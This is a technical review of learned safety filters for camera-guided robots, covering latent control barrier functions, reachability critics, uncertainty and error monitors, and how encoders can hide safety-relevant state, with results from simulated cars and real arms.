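The arm's action has seven components: three for movement, three for rotation and one for opening or closing the gripper. The discrete barrier condition isn't convex in the action, so the filter can't use a quadratic program. Instead, it samples candidate actions, as Tong and colleagues do, but there is time to sample far more than their ten random actions.

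Most of the candidates lie on lines between the nominal action, the safety policy's action and zero. All the movement and rotation components change together along some lines, while only one component, such as the upward movement, changes along others. There are 7,600 candidates in total, in nineteen sets of 400. The filter keeps those that satisfy the condition and executes the one nearest to the nominal action. If no candidate satisfies the condition, it executes the safety policy's action.

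The filter could score a candidate action by predicting the next latent with the world model and computing that latent's value, or by computing Q(z, a) directly with the critic. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues timed both methods on a graphics card with 48 GB of memory.

| Candidates | Predicting the next latent | Using the critic directly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41 ms | 0.3 ms |
| 30 | 115 ms | 0.3 ms |
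| 50 | out of memory | 1.9 ms |
| 3,800 | out of memory | 4.0 ms |
| 7,600 | out of memory | 9.6 ms |

The critic evaluates each candidate about 3,000 times faster with the largest set of candidates than the world model does with ten. It learned to score candidates from the world model's predictions, so most of the computation happens before the robot moves.

The safety policy's action also removes a problem in Tong and colleagues' method, where every random candidate may fail. For that action, Q(z, a) equals V(z) by definition, so the condition becomes V(z) − ε ≥ α(V(z) − ε). This holds whenever V(z) is at least ε, so the filter always has a permitted action in those states.

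But this also means that the filter checks the critic only against itself, because both sides of the condition are outputs of one network for the current latent. The proof by induction also requires that the value of the latent the robot actually reaches after the step be at least the score the critic gave the action. An exact solution of the Hamilton-Jacobi equation has this property, but a trained network has it only approximately, and the filter doesn't measure how far the value falls below the score.

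### Results with a simulated car

The simulated car moved at constant speed and could change only its turn rate, between −2 and 2. Two round obstacles with a radius of 0.5 stood in its way, with a gap of 0.3 between them. The filter received the car's heading and a colour image of the scene from above. The nominal policy was trained on 200 demonstrations, some of which passed through the obstacles. Each filter controlled 100 runs, with 27 candidate turn rates at every step.

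| Filter | Margin function | Average correction to the turn rate | Runs without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 41% |
| Switching | Classifier | 1.5 | 97% |
| Barrier | Classifier | 1.3 | 97% |
| Switching | Smooth | 2.0 | 100% |
| Barrier (LatentCBF) | Smooth | 1.1 | 100% |

The headline result is that LatentCBF makes corrections 45% smaller than switching does when both filters use the smooth margin (1.1 against 2.0). Its corrections are about 27% smaller (1.1 against 1.5) than those of the older design, which uses a classifier to decide when to switch. Both figures are fair, but the second is closer to what a user of the older filter would gain.

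The average covers only the steps where a filter changed the action, so a filter that makes small changes early could have a low average and still change more actions in total. The difference between 97% and 100% is three runs, too few to show that the smooth margin is safer.

### Lifting the bag

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues then used a real Franka arm, first testing a fixed diagonal lift with the gripper already holding the closed end of the bag. Without a filter, the sweets spilled in all ten runs. The switching filter barely let the arm move. LatentCBF removed the upward part of the movement and kept the sideways part, so the arm slid the bag along the table. When they trained the critic without nominal actions, the arm moved erratically and spilled the sweets in 20% of runs.

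The main test applied the filters to a complete nominal policy trained on 215 demonstrations, which deliberately included both good grasps, at the open end of the bag, and bad ones, at the closed end. The policy always attempted the bad grasp from the first of three chosen starting positions, always attempted the good one from the second, and could attempt either from the third. Each filter had 20 trials from each position. A trial counted as a stall if nothing spilled but the arm never lifted the bag.

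| Filter | Safe lifts from the bad start (of 20) | From the good start (of 20) | From the mixed start (of 20) | All trials: safe lifts | Stalls | Spills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 3 | 38% | 0% | 62% |
| Switching, smooth margin | 2 | 20 | 1 | 38% | 62% | 0% |
| Barrier, classifier margin | 0 | 20 | 3 | 38% | 62% | 0% |
| LatentCBF | 20 | 20 | 8 | 80% | 20% | 0% |

All three filters prevented every spill, but switching and the barrier with the classifier margin replaced spills with stalls. Switching produced no more safe lifts than using no filter. LatentCBF steered the gripper away from the bad grasp and towards the good one, after which the nominal policy could complete the lift.

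The overall percentages depend on which starting positions were chosen, and the robot needed no help when starting from one of the three. In the 40 trials from the other two positions, LatentCBF completed 28 safe lifts and switching completed three, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

LatentCBF still stalled in 12 of the 20 trials from the mixed start. The researchers explain that the filter sometimes moves the arm into situations that were not in the nominal policy's demonstrations, and the policy has not learned how to continue from there. This can happen even when the correction is small and safe.

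No spills in 60 trials is consistent with a true spill rate of up to 6%, if the trials are independent. The trials also used only three arrangements of the arm and the bag, so they give little information about a heavier bag or a different kitchen.

### Labels that assume the answer

Despite these results, LatentCBF has no formal safety guarantee. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues state that its reliance on learned latents, learned dynamics and reinforcement learning rules one out. The theorem about V requires an exact solution of the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, computed with a world model that predicts correctly and an encoder that preserves the information safety depends on. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) aims for a weaker guarantee, which holds with a stated probability, by using conformal calibration for a planner that works in a latent world model.

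Another method skips the Hamilton-Jacobi equation and trains the barrier directly on labelled images. Anand and Kolathaya (2025) did this in *Safety Certification in the Latent space using Control Barrier Functions*, using latents from DINOv2, the predecessor of the encoder used for the bag. They first trained a world model on 50,000 steps with random actions, then trained a barrier h and a controller together on about 250 runs. In the sign convention used here, the loss penalises negative h on images labelled safe, positive h on images labelled unsafe, and any controller action that is predicted to lower h at the next step. Another term keeps the controller close to a simple reference controller.

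The condition on the controller is stricter than usual, since h may never decrease, even when the margin is large. The labels are a more serious difficulty, because an image labelled safe must show a state from which the system can stay safe indefinitely, and a person can't tell that just by looking at the image.

Anand and Kolathaya's simulated car, which drives at a constant speed of 1, shows the problem. They label a square around the obstacle, reaching 0.7 from the centre, as unsafe and everything beyond 0.9 as safe, whatever the car's heading. A car at 0.9 that points straight at the square has 0.2 left in which to turn, so it can stay out only if its turning radius is 0.2 or less. At that speed, this requires a turn rate of at least 5 radians per second. If the car can't turn that fast, some of the labels are wrong, and so is any barrier that fits them. LatentCBF avoids this by labelling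 only whether a failure has already happened and using the value function to determine which other states are unsafe.

They tested the method in simulation on this car and on a pendulum. They show that the barrier separates safe from unsafe images and that the car drives around the obstacle, but they report no collision rates. They say the method encourages safer behaviour but gives no formal guarantee.

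A barrier that only has to keep the robot in familiar situations doesn't need images of failures. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (2023) took this approach earlier, with a filter on colour images that keeps the system close to a set of safe demonstrations. The filter improved safety in two simulated tasks, but it can't distinguish a dangerous situation from one that is merely new, so it has to avoid both.

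### Pointing out a hazard with a picture

All these methods fix the hazard before training. To make the arm keep a different part of the table clear, a user would have to label new images and train a new filter. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the user show the robot a picture of what it should avoid.

The encoder turns this picture into a latent, and the margin is low when the robot's current latent is similar to it. Similarity in the raw latent space predicted danger poorly, so a further network is trained to map latents to vectors whose similarity reflects the positions of the relevant objects. During training, every imagined trajectory gets a random recorded image as its hazard, so the critic and the safety policy learn to deal with many hazards. At run time, the filter predicts the next latent for the proposed action only, calculates its value and switches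 to the safety policy if the value is too low.

The user also has to decide how much resemblance counts as failure. Agrawal and colleagues set this threshold by conformal calibration on pairs of images that a person considers similar. With a permitted miss rate of 10%, the filter has at least a 90% probability of classifying a new pair of that kind as similar. This guarantee does not extend to the learned value function, where they use the same threshold and assume that its errors are small.

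In a driving simulation, the safety policy avoided the hazard in 92.4% of runs started from 250 states in which avoiding it was possible. A filter trained for one fixed hazard did about as well (90.8%), and a version that received the true positions of the car and the hazard succeeded in 98.8% of runs. The safety policy's failures occurred even though no nominal policy was steering the car toward the hazard.

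Agrawal and colleagues tested the filter on a real arm that a person steered to sweep chocolates across a table with a brush. Pictures showed where the chocolates must not go. They recorded 30 sweeps towards such regions and replayed them with the filter on. In fewer than 2% of the recorded states, the chocolates were closer to the forbidden arrangement than the threshold allowed. Three older filters, each trained for one region, did worse, and none reacted when the forbidden region lay between two of the regions they were trained for. Lowering the permitted miss rate from 10% to 1% made the arm stop the chocolates farther from the forbidden region, without retraining.

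The picture has to resemble something in the world model's training data, and the similarity network needs much more detailed labels than yes or no. For sweeping, these labels came from the positions of the chocolates in 300 labelled runs. It is less clear what number a person should assign to the similarity between two half-tipped bags of sweets.

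## When the world model predicts the wrong future

A latent filter allows an action when the outcome the world model predicts looks safe. LatentCBF's critic learned from such predictions, so it reproduces their errors. If the model predicts that a lift will keep the sweets in the bag, the filter allows the lift even if the sweets would spill.

Predictions are especially unreliable in situations missing from the training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car that must avoid two regions, one of which it never entered in the training recordings. When the model predicts a drive into that region, the car in the predicted images suddenly jumps to a safe place. A value function trained on such predictions learns that driving into the region is safe.

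The model can also be wrong about a familiar place. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 drives of a similar car, then added a slippery zone where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. At the same turn rate, its turns are 1.5 times as wide, so it has to start avoiding an obstacle earlier than the model predicts.

### A margin for errors in the latent dynamics

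In *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate how much margin protects the real system from such errors. Their encoder E turns a state x into a latent, and a fixed controller picks the action from that latent, so x determines both the true next state x′ and the latent z′ that the model predicts. The error of the latent dynamics is the distance between E(x′) and z′. Let e be an upper bound on this distance for all states in a region.

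Safety is a property of states, so it also has to be defined for latents. The *induced latent safe set* contains a latent only if the encoder maps no unsafe state to it. If 99 safe states and one unsafe state share a latent, the set excludes that latent. A robot whose latent is in the set is therefore in a safe state, though the set may also exclude the latents of many safe states.

Suppose h is a barrier on latents with Lipschitz constant L, and the controller satisfies the discrete barrier condition in the model, so that h(z′) ≥ α · h(E(x)). The true next latent lies within e of z′, so its value of h is at most Le lower:

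h(E(x′)) ≥ α · h(E(x)) − Le.

With L = 2 and e = 0.05, h can end each step 0.1 lower than the model predicts, and these shortfalls accumulate. If α = 0.5, h starts at 0.4 and every step has the worst error, h falls to 0.1, then −0.05, then −0.125, and approaches −0.2. It never falls below −0.2, because there the condition requires a rise of 0.1, which exactly offsets the error.

In general, the lowest value of h is −Le/(1 − α). By the theorem, the real system stays safe if every latent with h at or above this value belongs to the induced latent safe set and the robot starts at one of these latents. The designer therefore has to set the zero level of h inside the safe set by a margin of Le/(1 − α), the same formula as for errors in rendered depth. In the example, the margin is 0.1 at α = 0, 0.2 at α = 0.5 and 1.0 at α = 0.9.

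This worst-case guarantee requires the bound e to hold at every state the robot can reach under the controller. The barrier condition must also hold in the model where h is slightly negative, because it pushes h back up. The reachability value behind LatentCBF lacks this property even in its exact form, so small errors could add up without limit. A steep barrier, such as one based on a classifier, has a larger L and therefore needs a proportionately larger margin.

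Lutkus and colleagues tested the theorem on two simulated cars that had to stay at least 4.5 units apart. Their hand-written encoder reduces the six numbers that describe both cars to three: their relative position and the heading of the controlled car. An unmodelled disturbance could push the controlled car at a speed of up to 1, so e was 1. In continuous time with κ(h) = kh, the margin is Le/k, which is 0.5 for L = 1 and k = 2. They therefore set the barrier at a distance of 5. The controlled car reached its goal without coming closer than 4.5, although the disturbance always pushed it towards the other car.

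The guarantee was weaker in a second test, which used a learned encoder. A network compressed the four state variables of a pole balanced on a cart into two, and the aim was to keep the pole upright. The analysis used a Lyapunov function, but the error has the same effect as it does with a barrier function. With estimates of L = 25.6 and e = 0.0183, the theorem could show only that the function falls to about 3.13, while the largest region the theorem covered extended to a function value of 6.71. Lutkus and colleagues estimated the constants on a grid of points and acknowledge that this isn't a rigorous proof. They leave control from images to future work.

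### Bounding the error from samples

The error bound e is unknown for a learned world model. An engineer can measure the error at many recorded steps, but a larger error may occur between them.

She could rule that out by adding an allowance for the states between samples, as Yang and colleagues do for perception errors. This requires a limit on how fast the error can change across the camera, encoder and learned dynamics combined, and there may be no such limit when sharp edges are in view. For a bag of sweets, nobody can list the state variables that the samples would have to cover.

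Without a limit on how fast the world model's error changes, samples support only statistical claims about it. If 3,000 randomly drawn steps all have errors below 0.05, an engineer can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of steps drawn the same way have errors of 0.05 or more. At ten steps a second, a rate of 0.1% would still mean one error that large every 100 seconds on average.

She could also leave e unknown and calibrate the filter's decisions. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) set the filter's threshold from its scores on held-out unsafe actions, so that the filter accepts a new unsafe action with probability at most δ. This bound applies to a single step and requires the new unsafe actions to be exchangeable with the held-out ones.

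### Staying close to the recordings

If the model is reliable only near its training data, a filter can try to keep the robot near that data. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* does this using only recordings of safe behaviour. Training pushes the barrier function h above zero on recorded latents and below zero on latents outside the recordings. It also penalises h wherever a recorded action would violate the barrier condition.

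To generate latents outside the recordings, the method first trains a separate network to learn which actions the recordings contain in each situation. It then draws random actions, keeps those the network rates as unlikely, and uses the learned dynamics to predict the latent each would lead to after one step. The recordings must not contain states from which a crash is already unavoidable, so a person collected the data for the driving task by hand.

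The learned dynamics are control-affine, so the filter can use a quadratic program, and the whole calculation takes less than 5 milliseconds. In simulation, a round robot had to cross a room with an obstacle in the middle, and time outside the room also counted as collision. A car had to get round the corners of a corridor under a nominal policy that only drove straight ahead. The filter reduced the share of time in collision from 46.7% to 0.3% for the robot and from 81.0% to 1.6% for the car. A filter that limited the disagreement within an ensemble of dynamics models reduced it to 43% and 79% at best.

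These are empirical rates from 20 runs per task. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* does not claim forward invariance, because training encourages the barrier condition only at sampled points. Its examples of unfamiliar latents come from applying the learned dynamics to rare actions, for which the predictions are probably least reliable.

### Treating uncertainty as a failure

A wrong prediction can resemble the training data. The car that jumped out of the forbidden region landed in a place like many others in that data, so a check on the predicted latent alone would not detect the error. Seo and colleagues therefore assess the current latent and the action together.

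Each network in a deep ensemble is trained to predict the next latent as a Gaussian distribution, which has a centre and a spread. The uncertainty score u measures the spread of all the predictions combined, minus the average spread of the individual ones. If every network predicts the same wide range of outcomes, as they might for a wobbling tower of blocks, u is low. If each network predicts a different, narrow range, u is high.

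The filter treats a score u above a threshold as a failure, like a spill. Its margin function is the smaller of the ordinary margin ℓ(z) and a multiple of (threshold − u). Reachability analysis with this margin gives a safety policy that steers the robot away from unfamiliar transitions in advance, whereas an alarm alone would leave the robot without a response.

Conformal calibration limits false alarms by setting the threshold so that a familiar transition stays below it with a chosen probability. The calibration data contain no unfamiliar transitions, so calibration does not give a probability of detecting one. How well the filter prevents accidents therefore has to be tested experimentally.

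Cao and Bansal found that u hardly changed when the car entered the slippery zone, and stayed below the threshold until the car crashed. All the networks had learned from the same drives on a normal surface, so they made the same wrong prediction. Another filter, ACoFi, compares the critic's score with the target used to train it. That signal stayed at zero for several steps because the score and the target came from the same faulty model.

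### Measuring the error during operation

Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what happens next. After every step, the robot encodes the new image as a latent and measures its distance from the predicted one. In the slippery zone, this prediction error rose sharply, and their filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

The filter uses past prediction errors to set a radius around the next predicted latent. It then searches within that radius for the lowest value V and switches to the safety policy if that value is below a threshold. For example, with a threshold of 0.15, the filter switches if V is 0.4 at the predicted latent but 0.1 elsewhere within the radius.

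The filter sets the radius to a percentile of the errors so far and adjusts that percentile with a method called *adaptive conformal inference*. In the tests, the target was for 20% of errors to exceed the radius. The filter starts at the 80th percentile, moves up 4 points after an error that exceeds the radius and moves down 1 point after one that doesn't, so the changes balance out when 20% of errors exceed it. A cap on the radius, calibrated on recorded runs, limits how far the search can move towards latents that don't correspond to anything real. Until the filter has enough data, it uses the cap as its radius.

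Cao and Bansal's theorem limits the share of steps on which the error exceeds the radius. With the settings for the simulated arm, the limit is 30% plus 17/T for a run of T steps (47% for 100 steps), and it holds with a probability of at least 95% if the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs. The looser settings for the real arm give 45% plus 17/T, with a probability of at least 75%. A run can satisfy either limit and still end in an accident, because the excessive errors may come just before it. Cao and Bansal claim no formal safety guarantee and note that the filter is reactive, since the radius can grow only after an error has occurred.

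They also simulated an arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the model made only its natural errors, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others. They then worsened the model's predictions by changing its time step or delaying its images. Their filter now had the highest success rate, while the filter of Seo and colleagues had the fewest failures but often stalled.

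The paper tests four filters on a real arm that uses a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Each filter was run on the same 20 failed and 20 successful recordings in each of three conditions, for 480 runs in all. When the model received images that were ten steps old, about two thirds of a second, the paper's own filter prevented the most failures, twice as many as the next best. Its search takes about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the others, but this is within the arm's limit of 67.

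### Planning with room for error

*Pixels to Proofs* puts the allowance for error into a planner. The planner chooses a sequence of actions towards a goal image, together with feedback corrections for when the robot drifts off the plan. Around the predicted path it calculates *tubes*, sets meant to contain the true latent at each step:

1. A network estimates in which directions the next prediction is likely to be wrong, which gives an ellipsoid of possible errors. Conformal calibration on held-out steps sets its size.
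2. The planner carries these errors forward through a linear approximation of the learned dynamics, taking the feedback corrections into account.
3. It accepts only plans whose tubes avoid the latents that a calibrated classifier marks as unsafe. The tubes must also stay inside a larger ellipsoid that holds most of the held-out latents.

To keep the probability of failure over T steps to at most δ, the calibration allows a failure probability of δ/T at each step. A 5% limit over 20 steps allows 0.25% per step, which requires at least 399 held-out steps for calibration. The latent then stays in the tubes for the whole plan with a probability of at least 95%, provided that errors during operation are exchangeable with the calibration errors and the planned ellipsoids are large enough for the latents the robot visits. This probability covers only the latents, and the classifier has a separate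 calibrated chance of passing an image that violates the constraint.

The table shows the share of simulated runs that respected the constraint, with about 35 runs per task.

| Method | Arm joint kept out of a range of angles | Gripper kept below 9 cm | Rope kept clear of an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with tubes | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Without tubes | 100% | 31% | 69% |
| Without tubes or the larger ellipsoid | 100% | 25% | 78% |
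| Latent reachability filter | 100% | 0% | 37% |

The improvement in the two harder tasks depended on the tubes. Keeping the plan near familiar latents had little effect without them. Even 35 runs without a violation are consistent with a violation rate of up to 10%.

The planner replaces the nominal policy instead of correcting it, so it can't supervise a person or another controller. It also takes 0.36 to 0.65 seconds per step. The classifier's labels came from constraints that the simulator could check exactly, and the test on real robot arms used the planner without tubes or safety constraints.

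### When the filter changes the data

Latent filters can also invalidate their own calibration by changing what the robot does. Suppose an arm carries a globe past a vase in the calibration runs, and the safety policy then pulls the arm back in a way that never occurs in those runs. The prediction errors during this retreat may be much larger than the calibrated bound. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that exchangeability can fail if the calibration runs contain no recovery actions.

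If the radius has no cap, the prediction error exceeds it on 20% of steps in the long run, whatever the sequence of errors. But the method sets a cap from recorded runs, and if the filtered robot's errors are mostly above that cap, the radius is too small on most steps. Removing the cap would restore the 20% rate, but the radius would sometimes be infinite, and the filter would then have to allow for every possible latent.

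*Pixels to Proofs* takes its calibration data from randomised runs with varied starts and goals, and uses the larger ellipsoid to keep plans near those data. Neither measure makes the errors exchangeable, because a planner that searches for the path with the best predicted outcome may favour places where the model's predictions are too optimistic. These places can lie inside the ellipsoid.

A filter can drive the robot into situations that the filter then rejects. In the vase simulation, Seo and colleagues' filter repeatedly took the arm into latent states that it classed as unfamiliar, so the safety policy kept taking over and the arm stalled. The tomato tests didn't show this problem because the nominal actions came from fixed recordings and so didn't depend on what the filter had done before.

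Recalibrating with the filter switched on is circular here, as it is for the shield of Scarbro and colleagues, so an engineer eventually has to stop changing the filter and test the complete system. If 300 independent runs contain no accident, she can be 95% confident that the accident rate is at most 1% per run. This calculation requires no assumptions about the world model, but it covers only the tasks and surroundings she tested.

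## When the latent omits what matters for safety

A filter can fail even if the world model predicts every latent correctly, because an encoder may map a safe state and an unsafe one to the same latent. A *fiber* is the set of all states that share a latent. Let r(z, u) be the filter's decision to accept or refuse action u at latent z.

If x and x′ lie on the same fiber, r receives the same inputs in both, so it makes the same decision. If u is safe in x but not in x′, that decision is wrong in one of them.

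Mootz and colleagues note that this applies to anything computed from the latent and the action, including a latent barrier, a reachability value and a monitor of the world model's errors. More training or a different threshold can only change which of the two states the filter gets wrong. Earlier latents help only if they differed on the way to the two states.

Two states can share a latent either because their images are identical, as when the states differ only in a child hidden behind a parked van, or because the encoder discards the difference between their images. A second encoder that receives the same images can recover only what the first one discarded.

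### Hazards that the images don't show

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested latent filters on hazards that a colour camera can't fully capture. They distinguish an *estimation gap*, where the images don't show whether the robot is failing now, from a *prediction gap*, where the images show a failure once it happens but earlier images don't let the robot foresee it.

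An experiment on the estimation gap used a robot arm that held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. The nominal policy left the pan there. A latent safety filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials with colour and infrared images, but in only three with colour images alone.

In one simulation, a car heats up while it is inside a hot area, but colour images show burn damage only after it has left. Such a filter, trained only on colour images, learned to keep the car in the hot area, where no image would show the damage. When it was also trained on infrared images, the filter learned to drive the car out before it overheated.

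In the test of the prediction gap, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Camera images clearly show spilled rice but not whether the bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the world model trained on colour images gave a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that then caused a spill. With a touch sensor added to the gripper, the model made this mistake once.

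Kim and colleagues then used conformal calibration so that each filter would accept no more than about 12% of the movements that cause spills. To meet that limit, the colour-only filter had to stop any movement with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more, while the filter with touch only had to stop those at 24% or more.

| Filter after calibration | Pours allowed, full bottle (of 50) | Pours allowed, empty bottle (of 50) |
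|---|---|---|
| Colour images | 7 | 9 |
| Colour images and touch | 7 | 30 |

Both filters came close to the 12% target with the full bottle. But the colour-only filter allowed almost as few pours from the empty bottle, because it can't tell the two bottles apart. Calibration made this filter safer by making it refuse pours from both bottles, including 41 of 50 harmless pours from the empty one.

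Engineers can look for an estimation gap before they build a filter. Kim and colleagues estimate what fraction of the uncertainty about the safety label an observation removes. They train a simple linear classifier on the encoded observations and calculate

1 − (cross-entropy of the classifier) / (entropy of the labels),

which is 0 for an observation that reveals nothing and 1 for one that settles the question. Colour images of the wax scored 0.22 and infrared images 0.80. The classifier's accuracy, 87% against 97%, made the colour images look much better than they were, because most of the images were safe.

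A low score doesn't show where the information was lost, since the encoder may have discarded something useful before the classifier received the encoded image. There can also be a prediction gap when the score is high. Colour images of the rice scored 0.96 because a spill is obvious once it has happened. To find prediction gaps, Kim and colleagues let the world model predict 16 steps ahead and compare the predicted safety labels with the real ones.

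Another filter used the infrared camera only during training, when its world model received colour images but had to reconstruct both colour and infrared ones. This filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera, but it did so earlier than the filter with infrared input and at much more variable temperatures. It had apparently learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it couldn't estimate the wax's temperature from a colour image.

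### What an encoder can discard without penalty

The temperature of the wax was missing from the images, but training can also make an encoder discard things that the images show clearly. Many world models train the encoder and the dynamics together, so that the next latent is easy to predict. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, prove that such training can reach its lowest possible loss with an encoder that discards every unstable part of the state. (A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, predicts latents without reconstructing images.)

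Suppose a robot's state consists of two numbers and that, apart from the action's effect, the first doubles at every step and the second halves. If the encoder keeps only the second number, the next latent is half the present one plus the action's effect, so the model predicts it perfectly. Training usually includes a term that stops the encoder from mapping every image to the same point. The term that Toso and colleagues study favours latents that follow a standard normal distribution. If the second number is normally distributed, rescaling it satisfies this term too. The first number can then grow a thousandfold in ten steps without affecting the latent.

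In control theory, a system is *detectable* from its latents if every part of the state that cannot be inferred from the latents decays to zero on its own. For linear systems, Toso and colleagues show that a controller acting on the latents can stabilise the system exactly when it is detectable.

One remedy is to train another network to reconstruct a sequence of actions from the latents before and after it. If the reconstruction is exact and the actions in the data are varied enough, the encoder must keep every direction in which those actions can move the state. The latent then includes how far a balancing robot is leaning, but it can still omit the position of a parked van, because the robot's actions don't move the van.

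### The fiber defect

A safety filter doesn't need a latent that preserves everything. It can do without a quantity that has no effect on safety, or only a limited one. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, measure how much safety can vary among states with the same latent. Let h be the true safety function on states, and pick a reference state x_z on each fiber. The *fiber defect* is

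D(z) = the largest value of h(x_z) − h(x) over the reachable states x on the fiber of z.

If D(z) is 0.3, the true state may be up to 0.3 less safe than the reference state, and nothing in the latent shows the difference.

The defect adds a second margin to the one for errors in the latent dynamics. Let H be a barrier on latents that never exceeds h at the reference states. In continuous time with κ(H) = kH, those errors can push H down to −Le/k, the margin that Lutkus and colleagues derived. If D is the largest defect on any reachable fiber, then

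h(x) ≥ h(x_z) − D ≥ H(z) − D ≥ −(Le/k + D).

To keep h from falling below zero, the designer has to subtract both margins from the barrier and check that the barrier condition still holds at the new boundary.

Mootz and colleagues illustrate the defect with a state of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, of which the encoder keeps only x₁. The barrier on the full state is h = 1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂, and x₁ is fixed at 0.5. x₂ starts between −0.5 and 0.8 and changes at the rate x₁ − ax₂, so for positive a it approaches 0.5/a. The latent barrier H = 1 − x₁ stays at 0.5.

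With a = 0.8, x₂ never exceeds 0.8. The defect, measured from a reference state with x₂ = 0, is 0.4, so h is at least 0.1. With a = 0.5, x₂ approaches 1 and h can fall to zero. If a is negative, x₂ can grow without limit, which makes the defect infinite. The latent doesn't change in any of these cases, and the world model always predicts it exactly.

The same thing can happen with a physical system. Mootz and colleagues simulate a cart that balances a pole and has to stay within 2 m of the centre of its track. Without friction, the pole's motion doesn't depend on where the cart is. Their encoder keeps only the pole's angle and rate of turn. They compare two runs with the same initial pole angle. In one, the cart starts at rest at the centre, and it leaves the track after 9.0 seconds. In the other, it starts 1.5 m away, moving outwards at 0.5 m/s, and leaves the opposite end after 1.8 seconds.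 The latents, actions and model errors are identical in both runs, so no monitor of the latents and actions could have told the runs apart.

In a linear system, the parts of the state that the latents never reveal either shrink or grow by themselves. If h doesn't depend on any growing hidden part, the defect is finite, and every latent barrier that meets the conditions above carries over to the real system with a finite margin. If h does depend on one, the defect is infinite, and no continuous function of the latent can certify safety.

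The reason is that a starting state and two copies of it, shifted slightly in opposite directions along the growing hidden part, all produce the same latents and therefore the same actions. The shifts therefore keep growing, and h falls without limit in one of the copies. A certificate would have to stay below that falling value while its input, the latent, stays within a bounded region.

The result assumes that h is linear apart from a constant, that the revealed part of the state stays bounded, and that no hidden part is on the borderline between shrinking and growing. The cart's position is on that borderline, so Mootz and colleagues treat it separately. When the assumptions hold, an engineer can check the condition from the system's matrices before training a controller or a barrier. The condition is weaker than the detectability that a stabilising controller needs, because it places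 no requirement on hidden quantities that don't affect safety.

### Sixty encoders for one cart

Mootz and colleagues then trained 60 small encoders to compress the cart's four state variables into a latent of two numbers. Thirty plain encoders learned to make the latent predictable and to support a controller that imitates an expert. The other thirty also had to keep the cart's position recoverable from the latent with a linear formula.

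| | Plain encoders | Encoders with position readout |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the cart on the track in every test | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Average error of the latent dynamics | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Median estimated fiber defect | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Usable safety bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

A bound counts as usable if some latent still has a positive value after all the margins are subtracted. Since h is 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at its ends, a defect of 0.80 uses up most of the range before the other margins are subtracted. The latent dynamics error did not reflect this, and was slightly higher for the encoders with usable bounds.

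The last row shows whether the bound could confirm the plain encoders' safety anywhere on the track. It doesn't measure how safely they drove, since they controlled the cart almost as reliably as the others. In the one plain encoder that failed, the latent barrier was still 0.26 when the cart reached the end of the track.

The number of usable bounds also depends on k, since a larger k reduces the margin for model error. The table uses k = 4. With k = 1, only three of the 30 readout encoders had a usable bound, and with k = 8, all 30 did. None of the 29 plain encoders had a usable bound at any of the four values of k tested.

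These bounds are estimates from sampled runs, so even a usable one isn't a certificate. The encoders also received the cart's true state, which a camera doesn't supply, and Mootz and colleagues didn't build a filter from any of them.

### Counting overlap in a maze

An engineer who observes a bag of sweets through a camera can't calculate the fiber defect, because that requires the true state and a formula for h. She is more likely to have recordings of actions, each labeled safe or unsafe according to its outcome. If h is only a yes-or-no label, the defect equals 1 whenever any fiber contains both safe and unsafe outcomes, so it can't show which of two encoders is better.

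Mootz and colleagues therefore count how often safe and unsafe actions are close together. Two recorded images almost never have exactly the same latent, so they group similar latents and similar actions into *cells*. The *overlap* is the share of safe recorded actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

If a filter makes one decision per cell and must refuse every unsafe action in the data, it has to refuse every cell that contains one, including the safe actions there. The share of safe actions it refuses is therefore at least the overlap, and exactly the overlap if it refuses no other cells.

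For example, suppose 1,000 safe actions fall into three cells. The first cell contains 500 safe actions and no unsafe ones, the second contains 300 safe and one unsafe, and the third contains 200 safe and 50 unsafe. The overlap is 50%, and the one unsafe action in the second cell accounts for 30 of those percentage points.

They measured the overlap in a simulated U-shaped maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. A block in a random part of the maze appears in the camera images but not in the ball's measured position and velocity. Each action consists of five pushes. If the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes instead. An action counts as unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards. The recordings contain 3,000 runs of random actions.

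They compared three designs:

- The filter uses the *planner's latent*, from a world model trained without safety labels.
- The filter and a retrained world model share a *jointly trained latent*, with the prediction of safety labels added to the world model's training.
- The filter has a *separate safety encoder*, trained only to predict safety labels, next to the unchanged world model.

In each design, a small classifier scored the actions, and conformal calibration set its threshold so that the classifier should accept at most 2% of unsafe actions. The planner always used the original world model.

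| Latent used by the filter | Overlap | Unsafe actions accepted | Unsafe because of the block: accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's latent | 0.96–0.97 | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30% | 39% |
| Jointly trained latent | 0.94–0.96 | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 0.44–0.46 | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16% | 72% |

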